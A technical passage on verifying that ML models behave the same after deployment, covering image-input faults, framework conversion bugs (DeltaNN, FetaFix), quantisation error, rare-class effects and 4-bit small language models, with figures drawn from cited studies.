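In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 480 tissue regions on five pathology scanners and had a model outline the cancer in each scan. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. On a scale where 100 means identical, the scanners averaged 84.9, and the worst pair scored 75.6. The scanners' images looked much alike when the team pooled them, but differed clearly when it compared scans of the same tissue. A test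 should use matched images from both devices, because similar overall statistics can hide a difference.

*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that 3D object detectors for vehicles lost 19.6% mAP on average when the camera set-up differed from the one in training. The most robust design lost 7.2%. The cameras themselves had changed, so correcting the input software would not have helped.

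In *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation*, Bermejo-Peláez, Darias and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read rapid medical tests, using 22,576 photos from more than 20 phone models. For three types of COVID-19 test, they compared phones that had photographed the same strips and found no significant effect of the phone on accuracy. A small effect remains possible, and equally accurate phones can give different results on individual strips. Still, the result suggests that varied training photos and an app that guides the user's framing can keep differences between phones small. The researchers' software also rescales each image to the same average and spread, which cancels uniform differences in brightness and contrast and would cancel the scaling fault in the grey-pixel example.

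### The check, step by step

Qiu and colleagues built a tool to find input faults by comparing the device with a reference pipeline. Their method, with a few additions, gives a four-step check.

1. **Record.** On the target device, save the earliest version of each image that the software can reach, together with its orientation and colour format. Save the tensor too, which is the array of numbers that enters the model. On two Pixel phones, the tool's basic logging added no more than 3 milliseconds per frame.
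2. **Replay.** Run the saved images through both the device's input code and the original training code. A developer who rewrites the training code from memory may repeat the mistake that the check is meant to find.
3. **Compare the tensors.** Start with their shape, minimum, maximum and average for each colour, then measure the remaining difference. Qiu and colleagues divide the root-mean-square difference by the range of the values, which makes the results comparable between models. If the tensors disagree, compare the two pipelines after each operation to find where the difference starts.
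4. **Compare the predictions.** Feed both tensors to the reference model. Because the model and its runtime are the same each time, any repeatable prediction flip comes from input processing. The measures for counting flips are the same as for any other change.

The third step should come before the fourth because a fault may leave most labels unchanged. For example, a classifier given the wrong scaling range still seems to work, but less accurately. Engineers can confirm a suspected fault by reversing it. If the tensors match after swapping red and blue, the channel order was wrong. If they suspect the image decoder, they can compare hashes of the decoded images (short fingerprints of the data), as Cidon and colleagues did.

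The accuracy losses in the first four rows below come from Qiu and colleagues, who put one fault at a time into Android image classifiers.

| Fault | How it shows in the tensor | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scaling range | Wrong minimum or maximum; the image looks washed out | Accuracy falls by up to 20% |
| Red and blue swapped | The tensors match after swapping the two channels | Accuracy falls by 7–19% |
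| Image turned by 90° | The tensors roughly match after rotation | Accuracy falls by 21–39% |
| Different resizing method | Small differences, often along the edges of objects | Accuracy changes by 1–3% |
| Proportions changed | Objects look squashed or stretched | Error of 49 mm instead of 16 mm for Gao and colleagues |
| Different JPEG decoder | Small, irregular differences; the hashes of decoded images differ | About 1 point of accuracy for ResNet-50 in *SysNoise* |

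Replaying recorded images cannot test the sensor or the image signal processor, because replay bypasses both. To test them, engineers need to photograph the same scenes several times with both the development camera and the product's camera. If the model's predictions differ more often between the two cameras than between repeated photos from one camera, the product's camera has changed the model's behaviour.

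### Training for differences that remain

The simplest remedy is to use the same input code and settings in training and in the product. If the device has a fixed hardware decoder, developers can train the model on a mixture of decoders and resizing methods. In *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored between 72.1% and 76.6%, depending on the test method. When trained with randomly chosen methods, it scored between 75.8% and 76.4%. More general techniques were less reliable. Training on deliberately misleading images made the model more sensitive to changes in decoding and resizing, and ordinary image augmentation did not reduce its sensitivity to resizing changes.

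Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on Samsung photos and added a penalty whenever its internal representation of a photo differed from that of the matching iPhone photo. Instability between the two phones fell to 3.91%, which they report as a reduction of about 75%, implying a starting level of about 16%. Fine-tuning without the penalty reduced instability to 7.22%, so the penalty removed a little under half of the remaining instability. With only ten iPhone photos per class, instability was 4.22%. Using random changes to colour, brightness and compression instead of iPhone photos gave 5.12% with the same penalty and 4.52% with one that compares the model's predictions. The team tested this on two phones and five kinds of object. Ryu and colleagues raised the agreement between their worst pair of pathology scanners from 75.6 to 82.0 by varying the visual style of the training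 images, and to 85.4 by adding a similar penalty. The combination did not lower accuracy on the main task.

Fine-tuning a model on a few images from the new device is not always enough to improve it. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their ultrasound model on two images from a handheld device, its error against manual tracings rose from 9.49 to 11.79 mm. Using up to 27 images did not significantly improve on the original model.

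Correcting the model's output can also increase the error for some values. Olivares and colleagues fitted a correction that halved the Huawei's overall error, but the error between 5 and 10 units rose from 0.70 to 2.56. That range begins at the threshold they used for flagging a water sample, so the correction made the output less accurate where a decision depended on it. Fine-tuning also complicates a safety case because it changes the model's weights. This creates a new reference model, so developers have to repeat the tests they ran on the old one.

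## Checking the converted model

If the deployed model receives the right input but still gives different answers from the original, the next thing to check is the model file. A full-precision conversion should leave the calculation unchanged apart from rounding, so engineers can run both models on the same input and treat any large difference in the outputs as a sign of a fault.

### What a converter does

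A converter reads the trained model as a graph of operations, replaces each operation with its equivalent in the new format, copies the weights, simplifies the graph and writes the file. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a last stage, validation, which checks that the file follows the format's rules and that the model still behaves as before.

Many operations have no exact counterpart in the format a model is converted to. For example, PyTorch has one operation that returns the largest number in each row of a table and its position, while ONNX needs two. The same ONNX operation can also follow different rules in different versions of the operator set. By 2023, ONNX's developers had released 18 versions, with 149 additions and 217 updates.

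### How a conversion goes wrong

Some operations have no equivalent on the target device. *AIPC* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that moves PyTorch models onto Qualcomm chips. One object detector used Einsum, a compact way of writing products and sums of arrays, which the chip's tools did not support. The agent replaced it with three simpler steps: reshaping, transposing and matrix multiplication. Such a replacement can be mathematically exact, but a mistake in it would change the model, so the agent then compares the new outputs with the original ones.

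Another source of error is padding, the border of zeros that lets a convolution's grid of weights cover the edges of an image. Suppose a three-by-three convolution moves two pixels at a time across an image 224 pixels wide. TensorFlow's "same" setting adds one column of zeros on the right, while PyTorch models usually add one column on each side. Both outputs are 112 values wide, so comparing array sizes doesn't reveal the difference, but the PyTorch grid sits one pixel further left. A converter that confuses the two conventions shifts the image slightly at every such layer. A safety profile for ONNX is meant to remove ambiguities of this kind.

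Frameworks also store images in different orders. PyTorch puts the colour channels before height and width, and TensorFlow usually puts them after, so the converter has to insert a transpose, an operation that reorders the array's dimensions. As Louloudakis points out, two different transposes give an array of the right shape when the image is square. One of them swaps height and width, which flips the picture across its diagonal. Flattening can hide a similar mistake, because a 3 × 32 × 32 array and a 32 × 32 × 3 array both become a list of 3,072 numbers, but in a different order.

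Converters can also accept a wrong setting without warning. When Louloudakis changed the input size of a ResNet101 classifier from 224 to 299 pixels during conversion, 37% of the predicted labels changed. Finally, a converter may alter the weights, which it should copy exactly.

### Crashes and silent errors

A crash delays the team, but it rarely puts a wrong prediction into a product, because there is no working model to ship. A silent error produces a model that runs but gives wrong outputs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that such errors are generally hard to catch because what counts as a correct result depends on the operation and its input, so no single test covers every case. A converted model is easier to check in this respect than most software, because the reference model supplies the expected output.

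Rane encountered five converter defects while following the documented instructions for ExecuTorch, LiteRT, Core ML (Apple's format) and TensorRT. Three stopped the conversion with an error. In the other two, the converter wrote a file without reporting an error, but the runtime could not load it. A successful export therefore doesn't even show that the model runs.

Rane also describes a mistake that produces no error. LiteRT's 8-bit models return their scores as whole-number codes, which the app must convert with a scale factor. If the app skips this step, it treats the codes as scores. Wu and colleagues list other silent failures, including outputs that are all zero and arrays in the wrong order. In one of their trials, a small language model converted and ran but produced incorrect results.

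### DeltaNN: 36 conversions, four GPUs

*A Differential Testing Framework to Evaluate Image Recognition Model Robustness* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) presents DeltaNN, a tool for finding which parts of the execution environment change a classifier's labels. The researchers took the published Keras, PyTorch, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite (TFLite) versions of three widely used image classifiers, MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3. They tried to convert each version to the other three frameworks, usually through ONNX, which made 12 attempted conversions per classifier and 36 in all.

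The team compiled the models with Apache TVM, an open-source compiler, at three levels of optimisation. The lowest level only simplifies expressions, the middle one also fuses operations, and the highest allows "fast math", which can break the usual rules for floating-point arithmetic. They ran the models on four GPUs: an NVIDIA Tesla K40 in a server, an NVIDIA Xavier board, an Intel laptop chip and an Arm Mali chip on a phone-class board. MobileNetV2 ran on the Xavier only in its PyTorch version. The team compared the top label for each of 5,500 test photographs.

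Neither the GPU nor the optimisation level changed any label. With no changes in 5,500 independent images, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.055%, or 1 in 1,800, on the rate of label changes in each comparison. This is evidence that ordinary differences between GPUs seldom change the top label, but the test was narrow. TVM generated the code for all four GPUs, whereas product teams often change the compiler and chip together, and the comparison ignored changes in the scores. Louloudakis later used another tool, MutateNN, to insert faults into the compiled code, and some of these faults caused the code to produce different results on different GPUs.

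The results of converting models between frameworks varied widely. The June 2023 paper reports that 10 of the 36 conversions crashed and that up to 72% of labels changed in the rest. In the final figures, from Louloudakis's 2025 thesis, 11 conversions crashed, 15 ran but changed labels, and 10 changed none. All three attempts to convert a Keras model to TensorFlow crashed. The worst conversion that ran, ResNet101 from TFLite to Keras, changed every label.

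The 72% figure is hard to trace. The paper attributes it to ResNet101 from TensorFlow to PyTorch in one passage and to MobileNetV2 from PyTorch to Keras in another. In the thesis, TensorFlow to PyTorch shows no mismatch, and MobileNetV2 from PyTorch to Keras shows 47.2%. The nearest match is ResNet101 from PyTorch to TFLite, at 72.3%. The conversion that reached 100% must have been missing from the earlier results or scored lower there. The thesis figures are better to use because they are listed separately for each conversion.

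The worst cases were not typical, even in this experiment. Among the 25 conversions that ran, the median share of changed labels was 4.4%. Nine conversions changed more than 35% of labels (the count is 11 in the thesis's text, but nine in its table). Drawing conclusions about converters from those nine requires knowing what caused the changes.

### FetaFix: finding and repairing the faults

Louloudakis built a second tool, FetaFix, to find the causes. He first read 40 forum posts and bug reports about failed conversions and sorted the faults into six types. FetaFix looks for all six using ONNX versions of both models, starting with the image for which the order of their top five labels differs most.

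1. **Input processing.** Run the converted model with the image preparation of the source framework and with that of the target framework, and see which brings the labels closer.
2. **Input size and layout.** Compare the declared input sizes and correct any mismatch. Then look for transposes that put the data in the wrong order.
3. **Layer outputs.** Compare the outputs of matching convolution layers and rank the layers by how suspicious the differences look.
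4. **Weights.** Starting with the most suspicious layer, compare the weights one by one and copy the originals wherever they differ.
5. **Layer settings.** Compare padding, step size and similar settings, and restore the original values.
6. **Graph structure.** Compare the operations that lead up to the layer and replace any that differ.
7. **Retest.** Keep a repair only if it brings the labels closer to those of the original model. Stop when no labels differ, when three rounds bring no improvement, or after two hours.

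In step 3, FetaFix ranks the layers using up to 100 images on which the two models agree and the same number on which they disagree. For every number in a layer's output, it measures the difference between the models on each image, then uses the Kruskal–Wallis test to estimate whether the differences in the two groups could come from the same distribution. The layer with the most numbers that fail the test at the 5% level ranks first. About 5% of unaffected numbers will fail by chance, and a large layer has more numbers that can fail, so a high-ranked layer is worth inspecting but may not be faulty.

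The table lists all 15 conversions that ran but changed labels, with the share of the 5,500 images affected before and after repair.

| Conversion | Before | After | What FetaFix corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, TFLite to Keras | 100% | 0% | Padding, graph structure |
| MobileNetV2, Keras to PyTorch | 83.4% | 0% | Input processing |
| ResNet101, PyTorch to TensorFlow | 73.9% | 0% | Input processing |
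| ResNet101, PyTorch to TFLite | 72.3% | 0% | Input processing, input size |
| MobileNetV2, PyTorch to TensorFlow | 68.2% | 0% | Input processing |
| MobileNetV2, Keras to TFLite | 49.3% | 0.33% | Input processing, weights |
| MobileNetV2, TensorFlow to Keras | 48.9% | 0% | Input processing |
| MobileNetV2, PyTorch to Keras | 47.2% | 0% | Input processing, input size, layout |
| ResNet101, Keras to PyTorch | 36.0% | 0% | Input processing |
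| ResNet101, TensorFlow to Keras | 34.9% | 0% | Input size, layout, padding, graph structure |
| InceptionV3, PyTorch to Keras | 32.4% | 0% | Input processing, input size, layout, layer settings |
| MobileNetV2, TensorFlow to TFLite | 9.7% | 0% | Weights |
| InceptionV3, TensorFlow to TFLite | 4.4% | 0% | Weights |
| ResNet101, Keras to TFLite | 3.1% | 1.5% | Weights |
| ResNet101, TensorFlow to TFLite | 2.7% | 2.7% | Nothing |

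Five of the nine largest mismatches disappeared completely when the converted model received images prepared for the source framework. Image preparation had caused those five, not the converter. The experiment had followed the target framework's official procedure, which did not suit weights trained in another framework. A product team could easily make the same mistake, so the figures are still a warning, but they do not measure how often converters damage a model.

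Louloudakis reports that FetaFix repaired 93% of the problem cases, or 14 of the 15 conversions in the table. Of those 14, 12 then matched the original model on every test image and two improved. The 93% excludes the 11 conversions that crashed, which FetaFix does not try to repair. With those included, FetaFix fixed or improved 14 of 26 failed conversions, or 54%.

The 93% figure doesn't refer to individual faults either. FetaFix found 755 differences between the original and converted models, and 462 of them (61%) led to a useful repair. These included nearly all the weight differences (430 of 438), but only 12 of the 254 differences in layer settings and 4 of the 47 in graph structure. Most of the rest were harmless rewrites. For example, a converter might delete a separate padding operation and give the next convolution the same padding as a setting. An engineer who compares two graphs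 will find many such differences, and has to compare the models' outputs to learn which ones matter.

The one conversion that FetaFix could not improve involved two versions of the ONNX operator set, 11 and 13. The two graphs represented the weights differently, and the tool could not match the layers.

Because FetaFix keeps whichever repairs work on its test images, Louloudakis also checked the repaired models on 10,000 new photographs. The 12 fully repaired models again matched their originals on every image, and the two partly repaired ones differed on 0.28% and 0.66% of them. This is good evidence that the repairs work beyond the test images. In a product, patching the converted file is a poor permanent solution because the fault will return at the next conversion. Teams can instead use the list of repairs to correct the conversion settings or report the bug, and then convert the model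 again.

### A case of altered weights

Converting InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TFLite changed 4.4% of its predicted labels, though its weights and biases differed from the originals by only 0.0003 on average and 0.011 at most. Some label changes were trivial, such as wallet to purse, but others were larger, such as black grouse to bee. The changes were also uneven across classes, and every image of one breed of hound changed label. Copying the original weights into the converted model removed all the mismatches.

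The thesis traces the altered weights to two causes. TFLite's converter quantised the model by default, without a clear warning, and tf2onnx then mishandled the file while converting it back to ONNX so that TVM could load it. Elsewhere the thesis attributes the weight faults to tf2onnx alone. A phone that runs the TFLite file directly would not need tf2onnx, so some of the mismatch may come from the experiment and not from a conversion that a product would use.

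### How often converters fail elsewhere

Jajal and colleagues studied 200 resolved bug reports, 100 each for the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters to ONNX. Of these, 112 described crashes and 65 described wrong models, which were valid files that computed something different from the original model. Most of the faults, 148, arose when the converter replaced the original operations with ONNX ones. Because the study covers only reported bugs, its figures don't show how often conversions fail. Silent errors are probably underrepresented, since users can report only what they notice.

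To estimate how often conversions fail, the team converted 1,761 real models from the Hugging Face website, each available for both PyTorch and TensorFlow. Of the nearly 2,600 converted models that ran, only 20 gave outputs that differed from the original's by more than the allowed amount. The team also generated 3,544 artificial models with unusual combinations of operations. Only 1,244 of these converted and ran, and 320 of them, about a quarter, gave outputs that differed by more than the allowed amount.

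The limit was a strict 10⁻⁷. Single-precision numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so an output in that range fails if it changes by a single rounding step. Another testing tool allows 10⁻³. A model can therefore be among the 320 mismatches without predicting a wrong label. The test ran the real models on sample inputs that came with each model, so it could also have missed faults that appear only on other inputs.

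No single operation explained the mismatches in the artificial models, but 312 of the 320 models contained at least one sequence of operations that never occurred in a model that converted correctly. The converters' own test suites contained few of these sequences. A team with an unusual architecture therefore has less reason to rely on those tests than a team with a standard ResNet, which resembles the models that converter developers test.

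If the converter is correct, faults in the software that simplifies graphs can still change the model in the optimisation step that follows. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) presents OATest, which builds new graphs from patterns in the tests that compiler developers have written for particular optimisations. Even a limited version, which reused whole test graphs, found 11 bugs in TVM and 5 in ONNX Runtime. Another tool, DiTOX, looks for faults in the ONNX Optimizer, according to the reference list of *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026).

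### Why other studies found smaller effects

*An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) found almost no loss of accuracy from conversion. The researchers trained five small networks in both Keras and PyTorch, ten times each, and exported all 100 models to ONNX and Core ML. The ONNX versions predicted the same labels as the originals on the test data. Accuracy in Core ML stayed within 0.03 percentage points of the original, although up to 0.70% of the predicted labels changed.

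Several differences could explain the contrast with DeltaNN. The 2022 researchers exported each model once and ran it in software made for that format. DeltaNN's models often went from one framework to ONNX, then to a second framework and then into TVM, with a chance of error at every step. The 2022 researchers also used each model on the data it was trained for, so they had no image preparation steps from a second framework to apply by mistake. Their models chose from at most ten classes instead of 1,000, which may have left fewer near-ties.

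Rane's full-precision conversions changed no labels. His image classifiers had 1,000 classes, as DeltaNN's did, so the number of classes is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Long chains of converters and mismatched image preparation, both of which he avoided, explain it better, although the tools have also had several years to improve.

A converted model can agree perfectly with the original on easy test inputs but differ greatly on others. In the 2022 study, conversion to Core ML changed none of the labels that a Keras version of LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten digits, predicted for ordinary images. On images that the researchers had deliberately altered to fool the original network, 92% of the labels changed, though such images are not typical of normal use.

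### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and each one rules out causes that would confuse the next.

1. **Read the settings back from the converted file.** Confirm the input size, data layout, number format and operator-set version. This would have exposed the 299-pixel input, and it can reveal quantisation that nobody requested.
2. **Load the file in the product's runtime and run it.** Look for outputs that are all zero or not valid numbers, and confirm that the app applies any scale factor.
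3. **Feed identical tensors to both models.** Use numbers saved after input processing, so that a mistake in image preparation cannot look like a conversion fault.
4. **Compare the raw scores and labels.** Include near-ties as well as a random sample. A raw-score deviation of 0.5, about a hundred times the largest in Rane's full-precision conversions, would point to a fault in a similar classifier even if no label changed.
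5. **Test each conversion separately.** If a model goes from PyTorch to ONNX and then to a device format, run the ONNX file too. If it matches the original, the fault lies in the second conversion.
6. **Compare the weights.** This needs no test images. Turn off graph optimisation first, because fusing a convolution with batch normalisation changes the weights legitimately.

If the weights match and the outputs still differ, the engineer has to look inside the network.

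### Finding the first layer that diverges

The engineer chooses one input whose predicted label changes after conversion and one whose label does not, runs both models on them, and saves the output of each layer. The engineer then matches the layers of the two models, which is difficult because converters rename, merge and split layers. FetaFix matches layers by their type, shape and weight values, and pairs more than 95% of those that contain weights. Where one model has fused three operations into one, the engineer can compare only the output of the third. Both outputs must also be in the same layout, or a harmless transpose will look like a large error.

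For each pair, the engineer divides the root-mean-square difference by the range of the original layer's output, as Qiu and colleagues do for input tensors. How the differences change from the input to the final scores suggests their cause. Rounding errors start tiny and usually grow slowly, while wrong padding or a wrong transpose tends to produce a sudden jump at one layer. In the InceptionV3 example, where many layers had slightly altered weights, the differences appeared throughout the network. They were larger from about the 170th layer onwards for the image whose label changed.

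In a very deep network, saving every layer's output may take too much memory. The engineer can instead compare the two models' outputs at a layer halfway through, then search the first half if they differ or the second half if they match. This search can miss a fault because some operations hide differences. ReLU, for instance, turns every negative number into zero, so two different negative values become identical. The outputs at the halfway layer may also match on one image and differ on another, so the search is worth repeating with several inputs.

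A jump in the difference between the two models at one layer may come from a fault in that layer or from a small earlier error that the layer amplifies. To find out which, the engineer gives both versions of the layer the same input, taken from the original model. If their outputs still differ by more than rounding error, the fault is in the layer itself, and the engineer compares its padding, step size and weights. If the outputs agree, the engineer checks earlier layers, working back towards the input. After correcting the fault, the engineer converts the model again and repeats the whole comparison, because one fault can hide another.

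## Checking the quantised model

Quantisation changes almost every number in the network on purpose, so engineers can't treat very different outputs as a sign of a probable fault, as they can when comparing two full-precision files. They need to know how much error the format should cause, and then count the predictions that changed.

### The arithmetic

Quantisation turns a number x into a whole number q, called a code:

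q = round(x/s) + z

The scale s is the gap between neighbouring numbers that the format can represent, and the zero point z is the code for 0. The software recovers an approximate value from a code q by computing s(q − z). If the original value x is within the format's range, the recovered value is off by at most s/2.

Suppose a layer's values run from −4 to 4. Eight bits give 256 codes with 255 steps between them, so s is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the rounding error is at most 0.016. Four bits give 16 codes and 15 steps, so s is 8/15, or about 0.53, and the error can reach 0.27. The table shows three values in both formats, with z = 128 for eight bits and z = 8 for four.

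| Original value | 8-bit code | Recovered value | 4-bit code | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 160 | 1.004 | 10 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 131 | 0.094 | 8 | 0 |
| 6.0 | 255 | 3.98 | 15 | 3.73 |

The value 6.0 is outside the range, so both formats replace it with the largest number they can represent. This replacement, called clipping, causes an error of more than 2 here, far larger than any rounding error. Widening the range to run from −8 to 8 would prevent clipping here but also double the step for every other value.

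### Choosing the range

A quantisation tool can read the range of the weights from the model file, but the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, depend on the input. The tool therefore runs sample inputs, called calibration data, through the model and records the activations. The simplest method, min-max, takes the smallest and largest recorded values as the range, so a single unusual input can stretch the range and make the steps between quantised values coarser for all other inputs.

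In Shin's tests of DETR, an object detector, the detection score fell from 0.421 to 0.265 when ONNX Runtime quantised the image-processing half of the network with min-max calibration. A compiler from the chip maker DEEPX quantised slightly more of the network but calibrated with a moving average, which dampens outliers, and the score did not fall (0.438 before, 0.439 after). Shin attributes the gap mainly to the calibration method, though the two tests also used different image sizes and numbers of test images.

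Even with a sound recipe, the quantised model depends on which samples are used for calibration. Rane built an 8-bit ResNet-50 twice with the same ONNX Runtime recipe but different sets of 256 calibration images. The two builds disagreed on 3.44% of the test labels, almost as often as the 8-bit model disagreed with the original. A measured flip rate therefore applies only to the build that was tested. Teams should store the calibration data with the model, and can test a second build with different calibration images to see how much the flip rate changes.

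Per-channel scales help when parts of a layer have very different ranges. A convolution contains many filters, each producing one channel of output. If one filter's weights run from −4 to 4 and another's from −0.1 to 0.1, a shared 8-bit scale leaves the second filter only seven distinct values, whereas its own scale would let it use the full range of 8-bit values. In Shin's ONNX Runtime recipe, as in many others, each channel's weights get their own scale but all the activations in a layer share one, so outliers in the activations remain a problem.

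### Why two runtimes can round differently

An 8-bit layer multiplies codes and usually adds the products in a 32-bit integer. Integer addition is exact in any order, as long as the total fits. But the next layer needs 8-bit codes, so the runtime multiplies each sum by (input scale × weight scale) / output scale and rounds the result. Runtimes differ in how they do this conversion.

Suppose the sum is 4,100 and the multiplier is 0.005, which gives 20.5. A runtime that rounds halves up outputs 21, and one that rounds halves to the nearest even number outputs 20. Storing the multiplier with slightly different precision can also change the rounded result when the product is close to halfway between two integers. Each difference is only one step, but such differences can arise in many layers of a network. Shin found that different routines changed about 4% of ResNet-50's labels.

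Chen had removed such differences on a single GPU by allowing only powers of two as scales, which should turn the multiplication into an exact bit shift. When Shin tried this between an Intel desktop chip and a Raspberry Pi, agreement fell from 958 images in 1,000 to 919 or 869, depending on how Shin rounded the scales. The routines did not treat powers of two specially, and the restricted scales made the rounding coarser.

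The sums can also go wrong. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra describe an instruction on Intel-type processors that stores the sum of two products in a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 plus 210 × 90 is 36,900, which the processor clips to 32,767. Arm processors have no such instruction. In the same study, 8-bit versions of MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2 gave bit-identical results on two Raspberry Pi boards with different Arm processors, for 500 images per model.

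Two Arm devices can still predict differently. Shin ran the same 8-bit ResNet-50 on two Arm chips and found that they labelled 35 of 1,000 images differently. The two boards ran different versions of ONNX Runtime, whereas the Raspberry Pi test used one version of LiteRT.

### Label changes behind a steady average

On the Raspberry Pi boards, quantisation changed 40 of the 500 labels given by the 32-bit MobileNetV2 (8.0%) and 34 of the 500 given by the 32-bit ResNet50V2 (6.8%). The labels changed for the same images on both boards, so the cause was quantisation and not the processor. In a smaller network, quantisation mostly changed labels that the original model had given with low confidence (0.42 on average, compared with 0.83 over all images).

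Rane's tests of up to four 8-bit converters per network show how much the result depends on the network and the converter. The tests ran on desktop and server hardware, not phones.

| Network | Labels changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.4–8.1% | −0.15 to −1.86 |
| DeiT tiny | 3.7–9.7% | −0.06 to −0.80 |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 10–73% | −2.6 to −55 |
| EfficientNet B0 | 17–98% | −9.3 to −84 |

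The last two are compact networks suited to phones, and every converter damaged them enough for an ordinary accuracy test to detect. The first two are harder to judge, because several of their conversions would pass such a test.

A quantised model can also rank examples much less reliably while losing little accuracy. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) measures ranking quality with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. In its tests, an 8-bit Wide ResNet-50 lost only 1–2% in accuracy but 8% in AUC. A product that compares scores with an alarm threshold depends on that ranking. Search functions also depend on ranking. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) found that quantising weights to 4 bits preserved classification accuracy but changed the order of search results,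 whose scores are often closer together than a classifier's top two.

Reddi and colleagues warned of this problem in 2019, when they set the MLPerf rules. They said that giving up 1% of accuracy to halve costs is sensible for cat photos but risky for detecting pedestrians. Hooker and colleagues showed in the same year that average accuracy hides which decisions compression changes, according to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). Dutta and colleagues proposed flips as a standard measure in 2024. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) quantised a model that answers questions about images to 4 bits. Accuracy barely moved, but 265 of 9,000 answers changed, and the scores behind the yes-or-no answers shifted towards those the model gives when it sees an averaged image instead of the real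 one.

### Rare classes

Quantisation tools usually choose their steps to suit the data as a whole, so the most common classes have the most influence. *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling* (2026) argues that this squeezes rare classes into a narrow part of the range, with only a few coarse steps to separate them. In speech recognition, *TARQ* (2026) found that several quantisation methods harmed recognition of rare words, those occurring less than once per million, more than recognition of common words. Optimising one method for longer reduced its overall error but sometimes made recognition of the rare words worse.

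In medical image classification, *FairQuant* (2026) compared average accuracy with accuracy for the worst-served group. With 8 bits, accuracy stayed close to the original model's. With 4 bits in every layer, a ResNet-18's average accuracy fell from 50.6% to 23.4%, and its accuracy for the worst-served group was 19.0%. Giving some layers more bits than others, at an average of 4.07 bits, raised these figures to 45.3% and 41.5%.

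Some classes can lose much more accuracy than others when a model is compressed for its target hardware. In *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) used an AMD-Xilinx board to run models that label every pixel of a driving scene. They scored each class by the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, divided by the total area they cover. The standard model lost less than one point in every class after they pruned it (removed part of the network) and quantised it to 8 bits. A version that used the sigmoid activation function instead lost 2.7 points overall, but 6.7 on sky and 10.7 on the catch-all class "others". Because they pruned and quantised every model, the figures don't separate the two effects.

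Rare classes also need enough test examples. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) built an 8-bit plant-disease classifier with 120 classes, the largest about 152 times the size of the smallest. Overall accuracy stayed at 98.46% after quantisation, but later analysis of the fruit classes found a larger fall in recall, the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly. Fifteen classes had fewer than 20 test images. In a class with four test images, each one accounts for 25 percentage points of recall, so a team needs more test images of any rare class that matters for safety.

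### Small language models

The main reason to run language models at 4 bits is to save memory. The weights of a model with three billion parameters take 6 GB at 16 bits each, but about 1.5 GB at 4 bits, plus the quantisation scales. Many tools store only the weights in 4 bits and expand them to higher precision for the arithmetic. Others also quantise the activations.

Tests on actual devices are less common than tests on servers. *Nexus* (2026) names two benchmark suites, MELT and MobileAIBench, that run language models on real phones and measure speed, memory, energy use and accuracy. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) pruned and quantised models of about one billion parameters and ran them on a GPU, a CPU and a Raspberry Pi. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one compressed model scored 71% while giving the same answer to 97 of 100 questions. Its balanced accuracy, the average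 of its accuracy on the "yes" questions and on the "no" questions, was 52.6%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

*Offline AI Modules* (2026) tested models in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format from the llama.cpp runtime, on an NVIDIA Jetson board. It applied the same quality figures to a Raspberry Pi because both boards used identical files, and checked only that the Pi's answers were well formed. Michelson and colleagues found that some answers differed between a Mac and a Qualcomm board running identical files, so the quality figures need checking on the Pi too.

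The table adds results from larger computers. NF4 is a 4-bit format for weights, and LLM.int8() is an 8-bit method that handles outliers separately.

| Model and format | Test | Result compared with 16 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Q4_K_M | Four-option topic questions | Accuracy unchanged within measurement error; perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, 6.4% worse | Jetson Orin NX |
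| Clef-flash 9B, Q4_K_M | 2,400 public questions | 5.8% of answers changed | Desktop AI computer |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, NF4 | 520 harmful requests (AdvBench) | Refused 18.5 points fewer; 28% of outcomes changed | Cloud GPU |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, LLM.int8() | Same requests | Refused 10.2 points more | Cloud GPU |
| Llama 3.2 1B, NF4 | Same requests | Refused 0.4 points fewer; 0.8% of outcomes changed | Cloud GPU |

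The Clef-flash figure comes from Blagojevich and Sunderland, and the last three rows come from Abbas and colleagues. Four of the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested refused significantly fewer harmful requests at 4 bits, and none refused significantly more.

Part of that effect came from how they measured refusals. Their first detector searched for set phrases and found only a third of the refusals that two human readers had marked in a sample, partly because it missed phrases with curly apostrophes. The sample deliberately included such failures. With a corrected detector, refusals fell by 4.7 points on average at 4 bits. After adjusting for the human labels, the team estimated that harmful answers rose by 2.6 points. The two figures measure different things, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer.

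The scoring rule mattered even more in a test of whether models prefer true answers to invented ones. 4-bit quantisation raised SmolLM2 1.7B's score by as much as 9.8 points or lowered it by as much as 13.6, depending on how Abbas and colleagues presented and scored the options. Engineers should therefore score the quantised model in the way the product will use it.

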